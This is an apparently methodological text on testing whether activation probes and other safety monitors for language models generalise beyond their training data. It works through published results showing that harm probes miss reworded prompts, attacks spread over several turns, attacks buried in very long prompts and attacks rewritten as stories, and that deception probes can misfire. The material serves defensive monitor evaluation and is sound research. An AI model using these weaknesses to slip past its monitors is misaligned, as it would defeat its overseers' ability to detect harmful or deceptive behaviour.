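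A shortcut in the data is sometimes easy to remove. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. One sparse autoencoder feature had an AUROC of 0.82 on this dataset, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Removing final punctuation and spaces from every text would break this shortcut and leave the labels correct.

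Harmful prompts are more difficult because the suspect words are often the ones that make the prompt harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the words and the label together and kept the phrasing. They trained support vector machines on last-layer activations at the last token, using one malicious and one harmless dataset for each training set. Accuracy on held-out prompts was above 98%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should stop flagging these prompts.

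The table gives results for AdvBench, a dataset of harmful requests, with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset as the harmless class. For the last column, GPT-4o also reworded the cleaned prompts.

| Base model | Accuracy on original data | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and reworded prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
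| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns of phrasing instead of harmfulness. Phrasing clearly matters, but the test may exaggerate its effect. The reported percentages are consistent with testing on cleaned versions of all 520 AdvBench prompts, including those used for training. If so, most of the cleaned prompts had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training data, which made the test unusually hard. Keeping each prompt and its cleaned version on the same side of the train-test split would avoid this problem.

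The rewording experiment also needs a comparison, because a probe that classified every reworded prompt as harmless would produce the same last column. Rewording the original harmful prompts would show whether the probe still detects them.

In the same study, a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short phrases occur in each class, was 84–100% accurate on the original datasets. Vocabulary was therefore enough to do well on those datasets, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it. The probes also flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. These prompts contain alarming words, but many may also be phrased like the malicious training prompts, so either the words or the phrasing could explain the result.

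The base models did much better. When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three of them were right at least 96.5% of the time on four of the original datasets. Asking them the same question about the cleaned prompts would be an easy way to check that GPT-4o had removed the harm.

In one experiment, probes did about as badly on new data whether or not the model had been exposed to harmful requests in post-training. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca caught 33–47% of AdvBench prompts on three pretrained models without safety training and 34–43% on the instruction-tuned versions.

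*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) also reports that probes which score text as it arrives often flag harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms. It proposes a probe that requires evidence from several parts of a text before flagging it. However, probes in the same study still reached AUROCs of up to 0.9885 after fine-tuning taught the models a cipher that disguises individual characters. A classifier that matched the spelling of alarming words would fail on such text, so the probes may be responding to the concepts the words stand for, which is still different from detecting a harmful purpose.

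### Does the edited prompt still carry its label?

McKenzie and colleagues wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts for their high-stakes probe. One asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit doors. The probe classified this prompt as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". The deletion is a fair test because the stakes are about equally low with or without the word.

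*The Illusion of Intent* deleted highly predictive words on a larger scale, and the AUROC of linear probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is strong evidence that the probes depended on those words, but the deletions may also have made the prompts' labels wrong. Without "malware", for example, "Write malware that spreads by email" could be a garbled request for a newsletter, and no detector could recover the original intent from the remaining text.

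An AUROC below 0.10 is also much lower than missing information alone would produce, since the score would be near 0.5 if deletion had left the two classes indistinguishable. Instead, the probe scored the malicious prompt below the harmless one in more than nine pairs out of ten. The edited classes still differed in some way that led the probe to rank them in the wrong order. Editing both classes in the same way, and checking that they have similar lengths and equally natural wording, would help rule out an effect of the editing itself.

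Blind relabelling can show whether prompts still fit their old labels after words are deleted. If readers recover the old label for, say, 60% of the edited prompts, those prompts can stay in the test. The other 40% show only that the deleted words were needed to determine the label.

A safer construction keeps the vocabulary and changes the intent, as *The Illusion of Intent* did in a second test. An invented pair might be:

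- "How do I stop my ex from reading my messages?"
- "How do I read my ex's messages without them stopping me?"

The two requests in each pair use nearly the same words, but a reader can tell which one is an intrusion. Standard probes had trouble with these pairs. Training on such pairs substantially improved robustness in what the paper calls a preliminary pilot study. The test set should include both requests from each pair, because a detector that flags everything would get a perfect score on the malicious ones alone.

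Edited test sets show what a detector relies on, but developers cannot use them to estimate its error rate in deployment without knowing how often similar prompts occur there. If one in 1,000 harmless messages is phrased like an attack, a 75.6% false positive rate on those messages adds less than 0.08 percentage points to the overall false positive rate. If one in ten is phrased that way, it adds about 7.6 points.

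### Training on synthetic text and testing on real text

Researchers measure how well synthetic training data prepare a detector for real text by generating the training set with a language model and testing on text from elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, but these relied too much on certain words. They then had GPT-4o write pairs of situations, then turn each into messages with a specified tone, length, style and language, and finally rate the messages. After the researchers used the ratings to discard ambiguous messages, about 8,000 remained.

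The test data came from six existing datasets, which GPT-4o also labelled. The next table compares them with held-out synthetic messages. The last column shows how often human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels on a small sample.

| Test set | Content | Mean length in tokens | Word-frequency difference | Reviewers agree with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Messages like the training data | 99 | 0.02 | – |
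| HH-RLHF | Chats involving harmful requests | 276 | 1.77 | 89% |
| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 785 | 1.76 | 93% |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 328 | 2.50 | 84% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic chats with tool use | 804 | 2.11 | 87% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 170 | 1.81 | 92% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts designed to elicit harm | 23 | 0.82 | 75% |

The word-frequency difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the 5,000 most common tokens. If *q*(*w*) is the frequency of token *w* in the test set and *p*(*w*) its frequency in the training set, then

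KL = Σ *q*(*w*) · log(*q*(*w*)/*p*(*w*))

It is zero when the frequencies match. With natural logarithms, a token that makes up 2% of the test text and 1% of the training text contributes 0.02 × log 2 ≈ 0.014.

The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic test messages and averaged about 0.916 on the six other sets. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse on those six, so vocabulary alone can't explain the probe's success.

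The drop in performance did not match the measured size of the shift. Aya is the closest set to the training data in word frequency, but AUROC was 0.90 on Aya and 0.95 on HH-RLHF. Tests within the synthetic data did not predict the drop either. When the researchers trained on messages in one language, tone, length or style and tested on others, the change had no significant effect on accuracy. The drop apparently came from differences in the real text that they had not built into the generator.

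On the social media posts, the probe wrongly flagged short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?" On ToolACE, it missed cases where the stakes depended on how a company used the chatbot. For example, a routine request for a stock price becomes high-stakes if the user is about to trade on the answer, but the conversation may not mention this.

The test design limits what the average of 0.916 shows, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases that a monitor in use would have to score. Four of the six datasets also supplied development examples that helped the researchers choose the probe design, so only Mental Health and Aya were entirely new. On Aya, the probes beat every language-model monitor except the largest, but on Mental Health they did worse than almost all of them, for reasons the researchers do not know.

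GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could score well by learning to copy GPT-4o's labels. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of cases overall but with one another on only 78%. On Aya, reviewers agreed with one another 58% of the time, close to the 50% that random labels would give on balanced data. The Aya result is therefore better evidence of how well the probe predicts GPT-4o's labels than of how well it detects high stakes.

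Real text can also be unlike the text a classifier will see in use. Few people send doctors' reports to a chatbot in that form, so a company building a general assistant would learn more from its own users' medical questions. Training on synthetic data plus 256 labelled examples from the target datasets worked better than training on those 256 examples alone, so the two sources are useful together.

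### Who wrote the responses

Some monitors classify what a language model writes, for instance by whether its answer is deceptive. Their test data can shift when a different author writes the answers, even if the prompts and labelling rule stay the same.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy π(*r* | *x*) is the probability that it writes response *r* to prompt *x*. A response is on-policy if the monitored model generated it, and off-policy if it came from another model, a person or a template. The terms don't apply to monitors that read only users' messages, because users write those.

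An off-policy response changes the activations a probe receives as well as the text. The monitored model processes text it might never have generated, and its activations may reflect that mismatch. If another model wrote all the deceptive training answers and the monitored model wrote all the honest ones, a probe could learn to detect authorship instead of deception. It would then score well on held-out data from the same sources but fail when the monitored model itself deceives.

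A test of this shift could go as follows:

1. Collect responses to the same prompts from the monitored model and from another source.
2. Label all of them under one rule, without showing the labellers who wrote each one.
3. Draw training sets of equal size, class balance and typical length from the two sources.
4. Train one probe on each set and test both on new on-policy responses.

If the on-policy probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and the off-policy probe has 0.85, changing the author lowered AUROC by about 0.10. Testing the off-policy probe only on more off-policy responses would not show this drop.

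On-policy examples of rare behaviour are hard to get. If a model deceives users in one response out of 10,000, finding 100 examples takes about a million responses and a reliable way to recognise the deceptive ones. Developers therefore tell the model to misbehave, or write the opening of its answer and let it continue. Kumar's Gemma models, for example, lied when instructed to. Their answers were on-policy for those prompts, but perhaps not for the ordinary prompts under which a monitor would have to catch deception.

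McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their synthetic-to-real gap indicates how probes might perform when on-policy data are scarce. This estimate is indirect at best, because their test sets differed from the training data in topic, length and format as well as author, and the label concerned the stakes of a conversation, which don't depend on whether the monitored model wrote any of it.

### Tests based on known differences in use

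Kramár and colleagues based their test sets on how people would use Gemini. They expected attackers to reveal a harmful purpose over several turns or bury a request in a very long prompt. They also knew that harmless coding questions would far outnumber attacks, so each kind of attack needed a harmless counterpart. They built long prompts, up to about a million tokens, by surrounding short requests with public code repositories. For multi-turn tests, they generated conversations that became malicious and others that discussed security but stayed harmless.

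Long prompts were deliberately left out of the training data because storing and loading so many activations takes a lot of resources, but multi-turn conversations were included. The multi-turn results therefore show how the probes handle new examples of a familiar format, while the long-prompt results show how they handle a length they were not trained on.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
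|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, applied with MultiMax | 8.4% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

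Dilution can explain why averaging fails on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −0.1. The average is 4.95 in a 100-token prompt, well above a threshold of zero, but −0.099 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the attack.

MultiMax uses several scoring vectors, takes the highest token score from each and adds them up. Harmless text can't dilute the signal, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a 100-token prompt would set off the alarm 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59%. As a compromise, the rolling probe takes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest average, so several nearby tokens usually have to score high to set off an alarm.

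The rolling probe handled long prompts almost as well as the attention probe trained on them, without a 22-fold increase in training resources. But it missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of a set of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, a format absent from training. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both diverse training data and a suitable architecture. The most direct support for the point about data is that adding long prompts to the attention probe's training cut its misses on long attacks from 88% to 1%.

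Rewriting an attack as fiction can make it harmless, so the story test checked its labels by having an automatic judge confirm that the model's response to the story was harmful. This check depends on the judge's accuracy, but it prevents some failed rewrites from being counted as missed attacks.

The researchers designed the new probes to fix failures on long prompts and selected one for further experiments after comparing test results, so a fresh set of long prompts, perhaps with legal documents or chat histories in place of code, would give a less biased estimate. Some test sets in the table also appear to be small. The false positive rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the 11.5% for the rolling probe and the 3.3% for the plain attention probe probably represent seven and two conversations.

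### Eight datasets with one name

When a test set isn't tied to a particular use, "out-of-distribution" can refer to changes that have little in common. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes on sparse-autoencoder features handle changed inputs better than ordinary logistic regression on activations. They trained both kinds of probe on eight tasks and tested each on 300 altered examples, classing the changes as covariate shift.

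| Change | Tasks | Example of a question | Possible trouble with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another language | 3 | Does the text contain "living room"? | A French translation has the meaning but not the phrase |
| Altered names, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures | 3 | Is this person a politician? | A cartoon character's nationality or occupation may be unclear |
| Harder items from an existing benchmark | 2 | Is this sentence grammatical? | People may disagree more about difficult sentences |

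Logistic regression generalised better overall. A mixed collection is reasonable for comparing two methods on the same data, but the average is a poor guide to how either would perform under a particular change. A company expanding into France needs the first row, and one that expects misspelt names needs part of the second.

The "living room" task shows how specific the cause of a failure can be. The most relevant autoencoder feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected spurious features, but removing those that another language model judged less relevant raised the probe's AUROC by only 0.024. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. This is a failure only if the probe was meant to find mentions of living rooms in any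 language, rather than just the English phrase. The translated test measures performance on that broader task, although the original data contained only English.

### Building a test set from a description of use

Suppose a bank wants a probe to flag support chats in which a customer is probably being scammed. Its developers have 5,000 synthetic chats for training, all short and in English. They could build a test set in these steps:

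1. Write the labelling rule and settle the difficult cases. For example, does a chat count if the customer has already lost the money?
2. Read a sample of real chats and list how they differ from the synthetic ones. Customers may write in Welsh, paste in long letters or mention the crucial payment only in their fifth message.
3. Build a test set for each difference that is common or costly. Use real chats where there are enough, and edit or write others where there aren't. Change one factor at a time, but also keep a random sample of real chats in which everything varies together.
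4. Put scams and ordinary problems in every set, in the same formats and at similar lengths. If only the scam chats contain pasted letters, the test rewards a detector of letters.
5. Have people label the finished chats without knowing how the developers made them. Remove edited chats that have lost their label. Keep ambiguous real chats in a separate group, because the probe will meet them in use.
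6. Measure the intended differences, search for near-copies in the training data, and run a classifier that sees only word counts.
7. Divide each set in two, with related chats kept together. Use one half to choose the probe's design and threshold, and the other half once, at the end.
8. Report recall, the false positive rate and the number of chats for each set.

The number of chats matters even when a probe makes no mistakes on them. If its true miss rate is *r*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent scams is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *r* ≈ 3/*n*. A probe that catches all 30 scams in a test set could therefore still miss about 10% of scams in use, while one that catches all 300 in a larger set probably misses no more than 1%.

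A forecast of the probe's overall recall is the average of its recall on each kind of scam chat, weighted by how common that kind is. If 80% of scam chats are short, 15% develop over several turns and 5% include long documents, and the probe's recall on them is 90%, 70% and 20%, the forecast is 83.5%. An unweighted average would give 60%. The forecast holds only while the proportions stay the same, and scammers can change them. If they start coaching victims to paste in long documents, overall recall will fall towards 20%.

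## What a drop in score shows

Suppose a bank's probe for scam chats correctly classifies 95% of held-out chats from its training source and 75% of chats from a new source. The 20-point drop may mean that the probe failed to generalise. But the new chats may be harder to classify, or their labels may contain more mistakes. The proportion of scams may be different, the alarm threshold may not suit the new source, or the test set may be so small that chance explains part of the drop. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and each needs a different check.

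### Sample size and class balance

If the new test set has only 40 chats, the standard error of the 75% is 6.8 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 88%. The probe has almost certainly lost accuracy, but the loss could be anywhere from about 7 to 33 points.

A change in class balance affects accuracy even when the probe treats each class as before, because

accuracy = (share of positives) × recall + (share of negatives) × (1 − false positive rate)

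Suppose the probe catches 68% of scams and flags 2% of ordinary chats. If a tenth of the old chats are scams, its accuracy is 0.1 × 68% + 0.9 × 98% = 95%. If half of the new chats are scams, the same recall and false positive rate give an accuracy of 83%. The change in class shares therefore accounts for 12 of the 20 points lost, and the other 8 need a different explanation.

### Threshold or ranking

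A linear probe's score is *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*. If a new chat format adds the same vector δ to every activation vector, the score becomes

*w* · (*h* + δ) + *b* = *s* + *w* · δ

so every score moves by the same amount. In this example the amount is 4, and the probe flags every chat that scores above 0.

| | Old chats | New chats |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of four scams | 5, 3, 2, −1 | 9, 7, 6, 3 |
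| Scores of four ordinary chats | 1, −2, −3, −5 | 5, 2, 1, −1 |
| Recall | 75% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |

In both columns, 15 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is unchanged. But the false positive rate has tripled, and accuracy has fallen from 75% to 62.5%. Raising the threshold to 4 restores the old results.

To check for this, developers can choose a new threshold on half of the labelled new chats and measure accuracy on the other half. If accuracy recovers, the monitor still ranks the chats well and the threshold was the problem. The bank's customers would still have suffered the false alarms, so a misplaced threshold is a real failure of the monitor, but it is much easier to fix than a bad ranking. In David and colleagues' test with typos, a new threshold did not reverse the drop in score.

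### When the ranking is reversed

A reversed ranking, like the one word deletion produced in *The Illusion of Intent*, is different from an absent signal, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5. If the AUROC is 0.1, multiplying every score by −1 raises it to 0.9, so the scores contain plenty of information about the label but have the wrong sign.

A shortcut can cause this if its relation to the label flips. If scam chats were longer than ordinary ones in training but are shorter in the new data, a probe that responds to length will rank them backwards. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes classifiers that judge whether a statement is true from its wording alone. When transferred between statements about cities and their negated versions, such a classifier was right only 35% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers have found reversed rankings in deception probes too.

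An average score across datasets can hide a probe's reversed ranking on some of them. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Some of them used features that reduce the differences between layers to a single number, so the probe could learn little more than a direction and a threshold. Probes trained on different sources sometimes ranked the same test data in roughly opposite orders. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.8 on one dataset and 0.2 on another, its average is 0.5, the same as if it had found no signal in either.

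Small samples can also produce an AUROC below 0.5 by chance. For uninformative scores on *m* positive and *n* negative examples, the standard error is

√((*m* + *n* + 1)/(12*mn*))

The standard error of AUROC for a classifier that ranks at random is about 0.13 with 10 examples of each class and 0.03 with 200. An AUROC of 0.35 could therefore easily be chance in the smaller set, but it is strong evidence of a reversed ranking in the larger one. Even then, developers can't just flip the scores for new sources, because they need labelled data from each one to know whether its ranking is also reversed.

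### Harder items and the second ImageNet test set

The best-known attempt to explain a drop is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure, with the same photo website, similar upload dates and the same instructions to workers. Accuracy was still 11–14 percentage points lower than on the original test set.

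They considered three sources for the drop:

- Chance: with 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is at most ±1 point.
- Adaptation: years of tuning on the old test set might have inflated scores on it. But each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas over-tuning should have brought diminishing returns. (This doesn't rule out a constant loss that affects every classifier equally.)
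- Distribution: the new images might differ systematically from the old ones, despite the researchers' care.

The third explanation fits best. Workers had looked at each image next to a class name and selected those that belonged to the class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency, and it had a large effect on accuracy. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels:

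| Rule for choosing images | Mean selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the first rule was not a fair match, although it looks like one because the original images had a mean frequency of 0.71 in the same measurements. Only about ten workers had rated each image, so the frequencies were noisy, and the pool of candidates probably contained more difficult images than ImageNet did. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be above the true frequency by chance for a candidate than for an original image.

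They compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as double-headed ones but are unlikely to repeat it. When 40 new workers rated each image, the mean frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop.

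Most of the drop therefore seems to come from images that people also found less clear. Developers face the same problem when they match a new test set to an old one using a noisy difficulty rating. They should rate both sets again after the selection, with the items mixed together.

Images can also be harder for the classifier without being harder for people. In a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for classifiers as on the old images. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored images by how much they confused trained models and found more high-confusion images in shifted datasets. But such a score partly restates the drop in accuracy, because the models' shortcuts may cause the confusion. Using human accuracy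 as the comparison avoids this circularity.

### Noisier labels

If a share *e* of the test labels is wrong at random and the probe's true accuracy is *a*, then

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

With 20% of labels wrong, a probe that is truly right on 95% of chats scores 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 77%, so wrong labels alone could produce almost the whole drop. Blind relabelling of a random sample from each test set gives an estimate of *e*, the fraction of wrong labels.

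How often annotators agree with one another is a less direct guide. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained probes on human preferences and reached about 60–62% accuracy on HH-RLHF. It concludes that this is close to the limit set by label noise, because annotators agree about 63% of the time on that dataset. But the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the limit, which may be higher. If opinion splits in the same proportion on every item, 63% agreement means that about 76% of annotators prefer the more popular answer, and a probe that always picked that answer would match a single annotator's label 76% of the time. If annotators instead agree completely on 26% of items and are evenly divided on the rest, the limit is 63%.

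### The target-trained probe

Developers can measure several of these effects together by training a second probe directly on the new data and testing it on held-out examples from the same source. This target-trained probe serves as a reference for what was achievable there. Suppose it is right on 78% of the new chats. The drop then splits into two parts:

95 − 75 = (95 − 78) + (78 − 75) = 17 + 3

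Even a probe trained on the new chats scores 17 points below the old score, so those points would be lost without any transfer. The cause could be hard chats, bad labels or information missing from the activations. Only the other 3 points are due to transfer. For Checkervarty's instruction-following probes, by contrast, almost all of the shortfall was due to transfer.

The size of the transfer loss can depend on where in the sentence the probe is applied. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compared probes trained and tested on the same grammatical phenomenon with probes trained on one phenomenon and tested on another. Accuracy was on average 14.0% higher for the same phenomenon at the critical region of the sentence, but only 6.64% higher at the end of the sentence.

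The first of several limits on this reading is training size. If the original probe had 5,000 examples and the reference had 200, the reference's 78% may reflect its small training set, and a larger one might have reached 93%. The transfer loss would then be 18 points rather than 3. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) moved probes from one set of four-option questions to a harder one, GPQA-Diamond. Probes on the language model DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 67.77% with direct transfer and 67.78% after further training on the new questions. But that training used only 19 questions, so the similar scores are weak evidence that nothing was lost in transfer.

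*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses a better-matched comparison, in which the base model changes instead of the data. The reference is a probe trained on the new model's activations, at the same layer and on the same prompts. If the training sets can't be the same size, developers can train the reference on a quarter, half and all of the available examples. If its score is still rising when all the examples are used, it has not reached its limit.

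Label noise also shrinks the measured difference between two probes. If 20% of the new labels are wrong at random, the formula above converts measured accuracies of 75% and 78% to true accuracies of about 92% and 97%. The transfer loss is then 5 points instead of 3, and the new chats were hardly difficult.

The reference probe may also use shortcuts. If all the scam chats in the new source come from one branch and mention its name, the reference probe can learn the name and score higher than any probe that recognises scams. The gap then overstates how badly the original probe failed. A text-only baseline trained on the same new chats can reveal an obvious shortcut like this.

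A 3-point gap may also be noise. If exactly one of the two probes is right on a share *d* of *n* test chats, the standard error of the gap is about √(*d*/*n*). With *d* = 15%, that is 1.2 points for 1,000 chats and 2.7 points for 200.

### Recovered accuracy

A forum post from 2024, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, turned the same comparison into a single number. It trained about 1,500 probes to separate true from false answers, using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers of the language model Llama-2-13b-chat. For each test dataset, the reference was the best probe trained on that dataset, chosen on validation data. The recovered accuracy of a transferred probe is

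recovered accuracy = accuracy of the transferred probe / accuracy of the reference

with values above 100% cut to 100%. Among probes from the middle and late layers, 36% recovered more than 80%, and the best averaged 92.8%.

These figures are hard to interpret without the reference accuracies, because even guessing recovers part of the reference accuracy. On a balanced two-way task, guessing recovers 53% of a reference accuracy of 95% and 83% of a reference accuracy of 60%. A commenter raised this, and the post's author replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible but were not in the report. Subtracting chance from both accuracies helps. In the scam example, raw recovery is 75/78 = 96%, and chance-corrected recovery is (75 − 50)/(78 − 50) = 89%.

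The study also mostly avoided thresholds by checking whether a probe scored the correct answer to a question above an incorrect one. Where answers did not come in groups, it used the threshold that worked best on the test data. The recovered accuracy therefore measures how well the probe ranks answers, and a monitor with a fixed threshold could do much worse.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compare errors instead in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Their "relative regret" is the transferred classifier's error on the new data divided by the lowest error any classifier of the same type could achieve there, minus 1. If the reference reaches that minimum, the scam probe's relative regret is 25/22 − 1 = 14%.

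### Splitting a drop by kind of shift

A target-trained probe shows how much accuracy was available, but not whether the inputs or the labelling rule changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate covariate shift from concept shift. Let *Rₚ*(*x*) be the classifier's expected error on input *x* under the old relation between input and label, and *R_q*(*x*) its error under the new one. The two can be compared only on inputs that occur in both datasets, so they define a shared distribution

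*s*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*)*q*(*x*)/(*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*))

which is large only where both *p* and *q* are. Writing E for an average over the distribution named, the rise in error is then

E_*q*[*R_q*] − E_*p*[*Rₚ*] = (E_*s*[*Rₚ*] − E_*p*[*Rₚ*]) + (E_*s*[*R_q*] − E_*s*[*Rₚ*]) + (E_*q*[*R_q*] − E_*s*[*R_q*])

The first bracket is the cost of meeting more of the familiar inputs that were already hard. The second is the cost of a changed relation between input and label, and the third the cost of inputs that were rare or absent before. Suppose the bank has revised its definition of a scam, which affects mainly long chats, and has begun to serve Welsh speakers:

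| Kind of chat | Old share | New share | Shared distribution | Error, old rule | Error, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, English | 75% | 25% | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Long, English | 25% | 25% | 40% | 14% | 22% |
| Welsh | 0% | 50% | 0% | unknown | 38% |

The average error is 5% on the old data, 6.8% on the shared distribution under the old rule, 10% on the shared distribution under the new rule, and 25% on the new data. Of the 20-point rise, 1.8 points therefore come from harder familiar chats, 3.2 from the new rule, and 15 from unfamiliar chats.

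The method needs overlap between the datasets. The old dataset has no Welsh chats, so we can't tell how much of the 38% error comes from the language and how much from the new rule, and the formula puts all of it in the third bracket. Cai and colleagues estimate the shared distribution with a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones, giving most weight to the examples that are hardest to classify. Like importance weighting, this becomes unreliable when the datasets are almost perfectly separable.

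Replacing *x* with a coarser description, such as topic, gives more overlap, but the second bracket then also includes changes in the texts within each topic. Replacing *x* with the label instead lets the method measure label shift.

The split is useful because the brackets call for different remedies, as Cai and colleagues' experiments on census data illustrate. They trained classifiers to predict whether people have a job:

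| Training data | Main source of the loss | Remedy | Accuracy on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education; tested on Maryland | Changed relation | Add education as an input | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to 25; tested on all ages | Unfamiliar inputs | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25; tested on all ages | Harder familiar inputs | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

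They also examined a training method that makes the features of old and new satellite images hard to tell apart. It reduced the drop in accuracy from changed features, but the drop from a changed relation between features and labels grew, and accuracy on the new images was no better than with ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues applied this decomposition to census and traffic data. In 87.2% of the 169 dataset pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, a change in the relation between inputs and labels accounted for over half of the drop. They suspect that missing inputs cause these changes, and expect them to be less common in text, where the words usually contain what the label depends on. This is less likely to hold for safety labels, because datasets may define "harmful" differently and the stakes of a request can depend on facts outside the conversation.

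### Does the old score predict the new one?

On the second ImageNet test set, the classifiers kept almost the same order, and a straight line fitted their scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A classifier that scored 80% on the old ImageNet set would be expected to score 68.6% on the new one, so a drop of about 11 points did not indicate a defect specific to that classifier. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar trends for many other shifts in images. On a transformed scale, the old scores of 219 models explained 99.6% of the variation in their scores on the new ImageNet set. There were exceptions, however. For example, models that were 95% accurate on tumour images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on images from a new hospital.

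Later work has narrowed the claim. In Liu and colleagues' data, a changed relation between inputs and labels caused most of the loss in five examples, and in those the old scores explained at most 51% of the variation in new scores. They explained 75% and 84% in the two examples where changed inputs caused most of the loss. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the correlation, so that classifiers with higher old scores do worse on new data. The ranking of probes can also change, as it did in Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's study of learner essays.

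Two papers question the benchmarks themselves. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that the trend disappears when a shift really penalises shortcuts. They found the trend in most leading out-of-distribution datasets, which suggests that these datasets are poor tests of whether a model relies on shortcuts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models that scored higher on the old data did worse. Such a search is likely to find some such groups, but some of those they found made up more than half of the test set.

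## Why a change of task is a weak test

The methods for explaining a drop in performance assume that the task is the same for the old and new data. Researchers also test probes on a different task, and often treat this as the hardest test of generalisation. A new task seems further from the training data than a new month or writing style, so a probe that passes should also cope with smaller changes.

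### Three meanings of "a different task"

The phrase can refer to any of these changes:

| What changes | Example | Same question? |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | Is this solution correct? First for school maths problems, then for olympiad problems | Yes |
| The activity | Is this output correct? First for trivia answers, then for news summaries | In name, though the standard may differ |
| The question | Is this comment negative? Then: is this comment toxic? | No |

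*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) changes only the dataset. Its probes predict whether a language model's reasoning will end in a correct answer. A probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, did almost as well on the harder OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. The gap was slightly larger when a probe trained on OlympiadBench was tested on GSM8K. The paper calls this cross-dataset transfer. Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), calls a similar move between two programming benchmarks "cross-task".

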